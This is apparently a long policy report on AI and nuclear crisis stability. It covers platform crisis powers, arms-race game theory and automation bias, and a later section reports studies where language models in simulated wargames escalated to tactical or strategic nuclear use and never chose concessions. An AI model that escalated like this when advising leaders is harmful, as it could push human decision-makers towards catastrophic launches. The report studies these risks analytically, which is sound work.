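Insulating officials from social media does not stop the public from believing a false report and demanding retaliation, but platforms can slow the report's spread before millions of people see it. Workshop participants heard that slowing users down was one of the best ways platforms had found to limit dangerous campaigns.

In the workshop's India–Pakistan scenario, social media companies reduce all traffic but let posts from selected scientists and policy specialists spread normally. Participants doubted that companies could control what went viral and recognised that one company acting alone would achieve little. The companies would need to choose the specialists and rehearse the plan before a crisis.

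They would also need to know whom to call in government. A social media practitioner at the workshop imagined finding something alarming about nuclear weapons and asked "who do we really tell". The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, ran a proposal for the government and platforms to share warnings of influence operations that use AI. But The Cipher Brief (2026) later reported that the federal bodies built to counter such operations were in transition, with no replacement yet.

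The European Union already has a law for crises on large platforms. Under Article 36 of its Digital Services Act, a crisis exists when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A nuclear standoff in Europe would probably qualify. A board of national regulators must first recommend action. The European Commission can then order platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to:

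- assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat
- take effective and proportionate measures to limit that contribution
- report to the Commission on what they have done.

The company chooses the measures, such as changing its recommendation algorithm or giving more prominence to official information. An order can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. The act also provides for voluntary crisis protocols, under which platforms would name a contact for emergencies.

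The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36 so far. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Commission relied on its ordinary powers to demand information from X, formerly Twitter. Article 36 could help in a crisis that lasted for weeks, but it would be too slow to stop a false report of approaching missiles. France is the only nuclear-armed state in the EU, and the law does not govern how it handles social media inside its own command system.

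### Labels on synthetic media

Labels could help people recognise forgeries without platforms having to remove any content. China has required platforms and AI services to label synthetic content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act includes a duty to disclose deepfakes.

Labels work best on content from people who obey the rules. Someone who wants to start a war will leave them off, and viewers who are used to seeing labels may trust an unlabelled forgery more. Platforms can look for forgeries with forensic tools, but the proposal in The Cipher Brief describes these tools as far from perfect. Labels also don't help with genuine videos that are given a false date or place, such as the old footage of explosions that people share in almost any conflict.

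A leader's office could attach a digital signature to each important statement so that other governments could check that it was genuine. They could then treat a video without a signature as unconfirmed. The signature would not show that the statement was true, and it would be unreliable if someone stole the signing key or took over the office's account.

### Free speech and India's blocking orders

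India used much stronger powers during its fighting with Pakistan in May 2025. X said on 8 May that the government had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts in India, including those of international news organisations and prominent users. If it refused, the company faced large fines and its local employees could have gone to prison. X said that in most cases the government had not identified which posts broke the law, and for many accounts had given no evidence or justification. X blocked the accounts in India but objected to the orders.

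The argument for acting quickly is strong when two nuclear-armed neighbours are fighting. False reports of victories and atrocities were spreading on both sides, and any of these reports could make it harder for a government to accept a ceasefire. India could act within hours to stop some of them from reaching its own public, faster than any court or EU board could have acted.

But an order that silences news organisations can also silence the people who would correct a false report. India's orders also did not cover Indian television, where several channels falsely reported an attack on the Pakistani port of Karachi. Nobody can say whether the orders calmed the crisis, because there is no comparable crisis without them. Pakistan, by contrast, restored access to X, which it had blocked since February 2024.

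A government could also use a nuclear crisis as an excuse to silence its critics. Participants in the 2018 workshop described a scenario in which a US president cites national security to take over news organisations and social media. Trinkunas and colleagues add that influence operations may resemble ordinary political campaigning, and that a party that benefits from them has little reason to stop them.

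The First Amendment would prevent the US government from copying India's orders. The government generally cannot ban a statement just because it is false, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Officials may try to persuade a platform to remove a post but may not coerce it. In 2024 the court dismissed a case about officials' contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not settle where persuasion becomes coercion.

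Trinkunas and colleagues suggest regulating how platforms do business rather than what people say on them. Rules could, for instance, require platforms to show where content came from so that users could judge it for themselves. Platforms earn more when people stay longer, so they have little reason to replace appealing falsehoods with accurate but unwelcome information. But they might accept common standards that reduced their legal liability and spared them further scandals.

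Limits on sharing could also apply to every post, true or false. In April 2020, WhatsApp limited users to forwarding widely circulated messages to one chat at a time. The company said the spread of such messages fell by 70%. Platforms could apply a similar limit in a nuclear crisis without anyone having to decide what was true. The limit would also delay genuine warnings and corrections, so platforms might need to exempt emergency services.

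The safest rules for platforms would put a time limit on government orders, let courts review each one, and require the government to publish what it had asked for. These rules would still depend on the government obeying its courts during a war.

### Restraint between states

States could also agree not to target disinformation at each other's nuclear decision-makers, including the officers who assess warnings and the leaders who would act on them. This would rule out forging a rival leader's statements or inventing reports of missile movements. Leaders could separately promise not to make nuclear threats on social media.

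Both sides would benefit, since neither wants a nuclear-armed opponent to believe in an attack that is not happening. Disinformation can also mislead the government that spreads it, and Trinkunas and colleagues think that knowing this may lead some governments to hold back. Forged launch reports are not the only dangerous kind of disinformation. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Polina Sinovets argues that Moscow's disinformation about a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, risked a war between Russia and NATO in October 2022.

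A government could start by limiting its own officials' posts. Williams and Drew examined how officials used Twitter in crises from mid-2018 to early 2020, and mainly advised them to stop tweeting when tensions rise. They recommended relying on press releases and formal statements, which officials' accounts could then share. Under their proposal, the US defence and state departments would lead work on common rules, including a list of situations in which key officials would not post.

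Their reasoning is that tweets are fast, informal and open to everyone, so a boast meant for voters can alarm a foreign government. During the US–Iran crisis of January 2020, three senior American officials sent 136 related tweets in just over a week. In some they threatened Iran, and in others they said the United States wanted peace. Neither country had an embassy in the other's capital, so Iran could not easily ask which message to believe.

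Williams and Drew concluded that tweets were unlikely to start a crisis by themselves but could speed up one that had already begun. If so, silence would help only modestly, though it would have few drawbacks.

Limiting social media posts would have some drawbacks, because posts can also reassure people. Williams and Drew cite research suggesting that Twitter contact between the US secretary of state and Iran's foreign minister helped them build the relationship behind the 2015 nuclear deal. In his foreword to their study, the historian Lawrence Freedman says that short posts can convey urgent messages clearly if leaders use them sparingly. Sherwood and Withorne want independent experts to keep posting in a crisis, when they can explain events, and to post less at other times.

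### Why states might not agree

Disinformation is cheap and hard to trace. A government can spread it through private firms or automated accounts, then deny responsibility. A terrorist group could also try to start a war between two nuclear powers by forging a threat, and no promise between those powers would bind the group.

States would also gain unequally from a ban on disinformation. Williams and Drew found that about 18% of Americans used Twitter in January 2020, compared with 6% of Russians, while China blocked it. Russian and Chinese officials could address the American public directly, but American officials had much less access to theirs. A ban would therefore do more to protect the United States, and its rivals might ask for something in return. Trinkunas and colleagues suspect that governments avoid retaliating against influence operations to stay free to conduct their own.

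A broad ban would raise the same free speech problems as rules for platforms. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, already requires states to prohibit propaganda for war. The United States joined the treaty with a reservation to protect free speech.

States could avoid some of these difficulties with a narrower promise not to forge orders, warnings or statements from each other's nuclear leaders. This promise would not cover ordinary propaganda. States still might not be able to prove who had broken it, but a government that received a forged statement could at least ask the supposed speaker about it in private.

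A promise not to make nuclear threats on social media would be much easier to check than a limit on secret warning software, because anyone can read the posts on a leader's official account. Deciding what counts as a threat would be harder, since a leader can mention submarines or "grave consequences" without using the word "nuclear".

General commitments have had limited effect so far. In November 2022, the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Six nuclear-armed states belong to the group, including Russia and the United States. But in August 2025, Donald Trump announced on social media that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to statements by Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president. A narrower rule that covered only social media posts could lead officials to make the same threats on television,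 where they would be just as dangerous but perhaps less impulsive.

### A shared source of information

Participants in the 2018 workshop proposed an international body that could help even when nobody knew who had started a false report. It would collect data from sensors, human observers and people using a phone app. After checking unusual reports, it would send the same findings to the leaders of all the nuclear powers. It would have no role in peacekeeping, because participants thought a body that only provided information would be harder to corrupt.

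No such body exists, but one could give leaders a source of information that did not depend on their own software or an opponent's word. It would be especially valuable to countries with few sensors. But the nuclear powers would have to trust its staff and equipment before a crisis began, and they might refuse to share data that revealed what their own satellites could see. People would also submit false reports through the phone app, so the body would need sensors good enough to contradict large numbers of them within minutes.

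## Whether there is an arms race in nuclear decision support

Governments and researchers disagree about limits on nuclear software partly because they disagree about why states adopt it. In September 2026, Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to put AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems. Three months earlier, Scharre and Depp had judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

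Several countries can buy the same technology at the same time without being in an arms race, and each reason for buying it calls for a different policy. In a race, each state automates because of what its rivals have or what it fears they will have. But states might be willing to hold back if they trusted their rivals to do the same, or they might be replacing old equipment for their own reasons.

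### What each state is using

The fullest recent survey is *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), which SIPRI published in February. The United States has released the most official information, China is a distant second, and Indian officials mostly avoid the subject. The survey does not cover Russia or the other nuclear-armed states.

| State | Reported uses of AI or automation | Planned or possible uses | Quality of the evidence |
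|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Merging sensor data, analysing large data sets, cybersecurity, warhead research | Faster decision support, missile maintenance, communications | Many official documents, few technical details |
| China | Satellite image analysis, cyber threat warning, wargames | Early warning, missile guidance, decision aids for bombers | Contracts and research papers, few specific to nuclear forces |
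| India | Missile manufacturing, image processing on nuclear-capable aircraft | Managing ship systems, including on nuclear vessels | Press and industry reports, official silence on nuclear uses |
| Russia | Perimeter, which predates modern AI | Unknown | Cold War records and outside commentary |

Most documented American uses of AI are far removed from the president's decisions. The agency responsible for nuclear warheads uses AI in modelling and simulation. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, partly for work on nuclear weapons security. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reports that the Air Force wants a single AI interface for maintenance data on its ageing Minuteman III missiles, because the data is scattered across 60 disconnected systems. Agahi notes that US early warning is still semi-automated.

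US Strategic Command wants to use AI to support nuclear decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of bridging "the gap" towards adopting it in nuclear systems, which suggests that much of the work still lay ahead. Hays takes the testimony as a sign of growing momentum. A year later, Cotton's successor called AI "now integral" to the mission. Saalman adds that an Air Force nuclear weapons centre lists possible uses of AI in radios, aircrew terminals and the system for presidential conferences.

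China's military has signed contracts for satellite image analysis, a platform that warns of cyber threats, and software from a company that sells modelling and decision-making tools. An air force academy has reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic weapons. The contracts are good evidence that the military bought AI, but most date from 2020, and Saalman names none from the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles.

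In India, the head of a defence laboratory said in February 2025 that the laboratory was using AI to streamline missile production, including missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. India's French-built Rafale jets, which are also nuclear-capable, have a device that processes images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. Neither use involves advising a leader. A 2022 report by India's defence production department covers a wide range of military AI but does not contain the word "nuclear".

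There is even less evidence about Russia. The country still has some form of Perimeter, and it has Poseidon, an unmanned nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that worries American officials because it might be used by accident. But Poseidon is an automated weapon, so it is little evidence about the software that advises Russian leaders. France has upgraded some of its fighter jets with AI for targeting and reconnaissance. Outsiders cannot tell from Britain's pledge of human control whether or how its strategic systems use AI. They know even less about Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

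The SIPRI survey shows that militaries are adopting AI, but it provides little evidence about decision support. Many entries describe what AI "could" or "would" improve. Saalman suggests, for example, that India's older Mirage jets may have some AI because France upgraded its own. Other entries concern conventional work on aircraft that can also carry nuclear weapons, such as an F-16 that AI flew in a mock dogfight.

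### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company says the military has used its model, Claude, to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. Anthropic has not reported any use in nuclear command.

A hypothetical question about a missile attack brought nuclear weapons into the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about using its models against hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. In *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a defence official instead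 described a question about a long-range ballistic missile, asked at a meeting in January. The official said Amodei had replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

The company's objections were to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it was not considering any policy to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of an arms race in nuclear decision support.

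The dispute is better evidence of competition in other weapons than in nuclear decision support. According to The Republic, Michael called the company's restrictions an irrational obstacle to giving drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy, which the military wants to compete with rivals like China. He traced the dispute to a debate about Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system. Missile defence could affect nuclear decisions indirectly, because a state that expects a rival to shoot down most of its missiles has a reason to build more or fire sooner.

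### How a race would work

Two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing described the main steps in 2018, in a report that Saalman summarises. They wrote that American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers had made China and Russia worry about their ability to retaliate. With that worry, a race could develop as follows:

1. One state uses AI to find another's hidden launchers.
2. The second state fears losing its weapons in a first strike, so its leaders feel pressure to fire early in a crisis.
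3. To fire early, they need faster warnings and advice. They automate, perhaps before anyone has tested the software properly.
4. The first state now faces an opponent that could launch with less hesitation, so it shortens its own decisions too.

Both states in such a race may believe they are only defending themselves. Because of secrecy, each can assume the worst without proof that the other has automated anything.

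An opponent with faster software can launch sooner, which leaves analysts less time to notice preparations and diplomats less time to calm the crisis, although its missiles fly no faster. The pressure to automate is therefore greatest for a state whose weapons an enemy could find and destroy on the ground.

A state that feels threatened also has alternatives to automation. The Tsinghua researchers mention strengthening missile silos, deceiving the enemy's sensors and attacking them. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American warheads, considered how AI and better sensors might expose US submarines, and suggested exploring road-mobile missiles. That would be a response to AI that adds a new missile without speeding up decisions.

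### Why the diagnosis decides the remedy

In a simple game theory model, two states each choose to automate nuclear decision support or hold back. The model shows how much depends on the reward for automating while the other state holds back. Each number represents how good an outcome is for the state making the choice, and its rival faces the same numbers. The numbers are invented, and only their order and relative size matter.

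Suppose first that automating alone brings a large advantage:

| This state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Automate | 4 | 1 |

A state that automates gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival automates too. Each state therefore automates regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still does best by automating.

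Limits on automation can solve this problem if compliance is verified. Suppose that when a state is caught cheating, its rival automates too, so the cheater loses its lead and its payoff falls from 4 to 1. Cheating then has a lower expected payoff than restraint if the chance of being caught is above one in three. Inspections would not have to be perfect, but Lin doubts that they can work for software.

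Now suppose that automating alone pays only 2, perhaps because the extra speed is worth little and the software adds a risk of accidents:

| This state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Automate | 2 | 1 |

A state that is sure its rival will show restraint now prefers restraint too. If the rival shows restraint with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from automating. Restraint is better when *p* is above one half. This is an assurance game, and credible pledges, exchanges of information or visits may be enough to raise each side's estimate of *p* above one half.

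The more a state gains by automating alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will show restraint before restraint is its own better choice. If the reward for automating alone is 1, a one-in-three chance of the rival's restraint is enough. If the reward is 2.5, the chance must be above two in three. At 3, restraint is never the better choice, however much the state trusts its rival.

In an assurance game, both states would prefer mutual restraint, but each will automate if it expects the other to. Officials and campaigners could therefore help to start a race by announcing that one is under way.

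Neither table fits states that are modernising in parallel. A government that replaces worn-out equipment may gain the same benefit whatever its rival does, and lose nothing if its rival modernises too. It would then have no reason to give up its own software in exchange for limits on its rival's. The useful remedies would be those a state can apply on its own, such as testing, independent warning channels and fail-safe reviews.

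### Evidence that states are reacting to one another

The strongest evidence of a race concerns the search for hidden weapons. Chinese researchers closely follow American advances in detection, tracking and targeting, and Saalman thinks this influences Chinese research, whether the aim is to copy American systems or counter them.

Two former US officials describe similar pressure on the American side in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, says the United States would not want to give up using AI to find submarines, and would try to match or stay ahead of other countries. US war plans include attacking an enemy's nuclear forces, so finding them is valuable. Vaddi does not think submarines are close to becoming easy to find. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, is more worried, and says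 the US cannot count on hiding its submarines over the next five to ten years. If either country expects a large gain from finding the other's submarines first, the prisoner's dilemma is a reasonable description of their situation.

The evidence is weaker for software that advises leaders. Kimball names no programmes to support his claim of a race. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that AI is already used for targeting and decision support in the nuclear enterprise, but does not name the countries. Admiral Rich Correll, who took over US Strategic Command in December 2025, told Congress that AI was changing war and that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were upsetting the balance of power, according to The Washington Times (2026). He was describing threats in general and did not, in those remarks, attribute the command's use of AI to a rival's nuclear software.

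Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, warns of a "race to the bottom" if the United States adopts safeguards by itself. He writes that the Trump administration rolled back the Biden-Xi agreement on human control, but the Pentagon said in February 2026 that it intended to keep the pledge.

### Evidence that assurance could work

States seem to see little benefit in automating the launch decision itself. McGuire recalls that when he suggested in 2021 that the US government rule it out, Pentagon officials asked "Why would anyone do that?" He thinks removing the president from the decision would add a great deal of risk for very little benefit, because the United States has planned extensively for an attack on its leaders. If Chinese and Russian officials reach the same conclusion, a pledge could be enough to keep all three countries from automating the decision.

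Other evidence makes it look more attractive for a state to automate when its rivals don't. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments tentatively suggest that an automated threat can win concessions. McGuire says the Pentagon is reluctant to set firm limits on automation beyond the first decision to use nuclear weapons, because it expects automation to bring military dominance.

Governments may have time to build confidence in each other. Perry World House argues that militaries adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply during the several years when their systems are still being developed. But nuclear-armed states have so far responded to rising dangers by investing in deterrence. It is hard to argue that each side now thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint.

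### Evidence of parallel modernisation

The age of the equipment explains much of the American work. Many parts of US NC3 use analogue technology, and Hays writes that the military is only now replacing it with digital systems. The military would have to do this even if no other country had AI. The plan for the Minuteman III follows from the age of the missiles and the state of their records. India's use of AI in missile factories looks like an attempt to make production more efficient.

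Rivals still influence these programmes. Hays lists China's growing arsenal and Russia's hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons among the reasons for modernising NC3. But in this case the United States is responding to other countries' weapons rather than to the software that advises their leaders.

Perimeter is a similar case. McGuire says Russia built it because its leaders distrusted their own people, who might not carry out an order to launch, and not to close a "dead hand gap" with the United States. The Soviets feared that American missiles would strike their leadership, but the United States had no automated launch system for them to match.

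For early warning and decision support, parallel modernisation fits the public evidence best. This conclusion is tentative because most of that evidence comes from the United States and a secret race would leave few public traces. Vaddi calls the way each country is putting AI into its military a "well-kept secret". The pattern may also vary by function, with an assurance game over launch authority, parallel modernisation in warning and advice, and a prisoner's dilemma in the search for submarines and mobile launchers. If so, competition in sensors could cause limits that cover only decision support to fail.

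### What would tell the three apart

A state that changes its plans when it learns something new about a rival may be in an arms race. In an assurance game, a state should slow its programme if it is convinced that the rival has held back, and speed it up if it learns that the rival has a new system. Budget requests and military requirements would be evidence of this if officials explained their reasons in them. Citing broken equipment would suggest modernisation, while citing a rival's faster decisions would suggest a race.

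A lack of reaction to a rival's automation would be harder to interpret, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma automates regardless of what its rival does, and so does a state that is simply replacing old computers. To tell them apart, someone would have to offer a limit that both sides could check. A state in a prisoner's dilemma should want the limit, since it would gain from its rival's restraint, while a state that was only modernising would have little reason to accept it.

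In May 2024, the United States and China held their first government talks on AI, which did not test whether there is an arms race in nuclear decision support. The Americans reportedly wanted to discuss managing competition responsibly, while the Chinese wanted looser limits on technology transfers and joint research.

Exercises could help measure the reward for automating when a rival does not. One team of officers would work with decision-support software and another without it, and observers would record how many minutes the software saved and how many false warnings each team accepted. If the software saved little time or added many errors, automating alone would be worth less than many planners assume. A government could run the exercise in secret and still learn which of the two tables better described its own position.

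A rival would also want to know how the state used the minutes it saved. The state might reassure the rival somewhat by publishing a procedure for using them to check warnings, but if it rewrote its war plans to launch sooner, the rival would have good reason to treat the software as part of a race.

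## Whether people keep control when machines advise them

Every promise to keep a human in the loop relies on the person who must approve an action to judge it rather than simply accept the software's recommendation. US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans" (quoted in Mishra and Reiner). But a person with full authority over a decision can still approve whatever the software recommends.

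Human approval gives people control only if they approve good recommendations more often than bad ones. An officer who approves 95% of all recommendations, right or wrong, sometimes refuses but lets wrong advice through at the same rate as right advice. A second officer who approves 95% of correct recommendations and only 10% of wrong ones stops most errors, but both officers would satisfy the usual pledge to keep a human in the decision.

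### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested students on a simple flight simulator with accurate gauges. Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, compared with 3% for the same events among students without the aid.

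More accurate software can make people worse at catching its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from relying too much on automation when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. As a hypothetical example, if software is wrong once in 100 cases and its users catch 90% of the errors, one error in 1,000 cases gets through. If engineers make the software ten times more accurate but its users relax and catch only 20% of the errors, the rate falls only to 0.8 in 1,000.

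Time pressure and small staffs leave people less opportunity to check a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues describe how about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps find targets. They matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. This is much more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) doubted that AI would necessarily give leaders more time. Quick analysis might encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict.

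Software can also limit a decision by choosing which options a leader sees, because the leader can reject them all but cannot choose one that nobody has presented. The workshop participants wanted more research on how people react to the framing and pattern of options. They also worried, based on expert opinion rather than measurements, that officers who relied on AI would lose skills and critical thinking and might panic if the system failed.

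People also make the opposite error, known as algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's output when it is right. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system correctly identified an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation gave a slightly different account, in which the ship's data correctly showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

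### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew checked for a friendly identification signal, received none, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

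In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed and that the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

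On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer meant only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode, so they fired.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews learned to trust its software. This made sense for defence against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot faced only nine ballistic missile attacks. The problem is worse for nuclear warning, because real attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false.

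A Patriot crew can fire on its own, whereas a nuclear warning passes through several command posts before it reaches a president. The Patriot cases are therefore weak evidence about how often a false nuclear warning would lead to a launch, but much better evidence that human approval is a poor safeguard when the person has a minute to decide, no second source of information, and training that favours firing.

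### Experiments with military advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in security decisions, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they told participants that its source had been extensively tested.

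People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias peaked among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. The result for the most knowledgeable group is uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions in a short AI quiz correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original study. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

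| Response to AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but they did not test either directly. The public took part in 2022, before most people had used modern AI tools. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice compared with 52% for the public, although the adjusted figures account for this.

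Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, but the row probably overstates it. The totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer already agreed with the AI. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about misplaced trust than about misplaced distrust.

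The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when they heard that a source had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when they heard that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the descriptions in the experiment did not indicate whether the advice was right. If a military overstated how well it had tested a system, officers who sensibly paid attention to testing could be misled more than others.

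Even the cadets accepted wrong advice in about one case in 12 when they could have checked it. They judged pictures of aircraft in a survey, without danger or fatigue, and the design could not measure errors of omission. It would be a mistake to apply their error rate to a warning centre, where officers have more training but face far greater pressure.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

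If people sometimes accept bad advice, it matters how often a machine gives it. Researchers have begun to study this by having language models make decisions in wargames. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

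Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and longer games in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In each game, two players drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

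Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more severe.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. That figure covers alerts and threats as well as nuclear use, although Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) described it as the response to nuclear use. The rate was 18% after moves at the level of tactical use.

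The rate of actual nuclear use may also be lower than 95%. That figure counts every game that reached "limited nuclear use" or a higher step, and two of the higher steps are threats against cities, not attacks.

Three games ended in strategic nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the accident rule escalated to strategic nuclear war. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the paper still describes GPT as "willing" to go to that level.

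GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its share of wins rose from zero to 75% when there was a deadline. A government that tested such a model only in crises without deadlines could wrongly conclude that it was safely cautious.

The forecasts are especially relevant to decision support, because a real leader might ask software what an opponent will do next. Claude's forecasts were close to the rival's actual move 66% of the time, against 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. Each model badly underestimated its rival in 6% to 11% of its forecasts. In two games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear use just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. In one of those games, Gemini had already noted that earlier empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike.

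### What the games can show about advice to leaders

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities earned much less territory unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, Payne told the models that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate". A model that made concessions would usually have lost ground, so the absence of concessions may be due as much to the scoring as to the models.

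Two replies in War on the Rocks offer other explanations. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame models' training data. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and their private doubts rarely become training data. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how human leaders behave.

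In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI models escalate because of the objectives the game gives them. In their small trials, two nuclear-armed states repeatedly found ways out of a border crisis. Nuclear use began only when the researchers told one side to resolve the dispute on its terms. The players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs cannot show whether the objectives or the format of the moves mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only those two factors.

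If League and Dawson are right, the danger would also exist outside a game, because a military headquarters normally gives its planners an objective and asks them for a list of options.

Later tests support the view that the set-up strongly affects the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state facing an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios by specialists in international relations, with different states and wording. It asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

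All three studies included GPT-5.2, with very different results:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used or recommended nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
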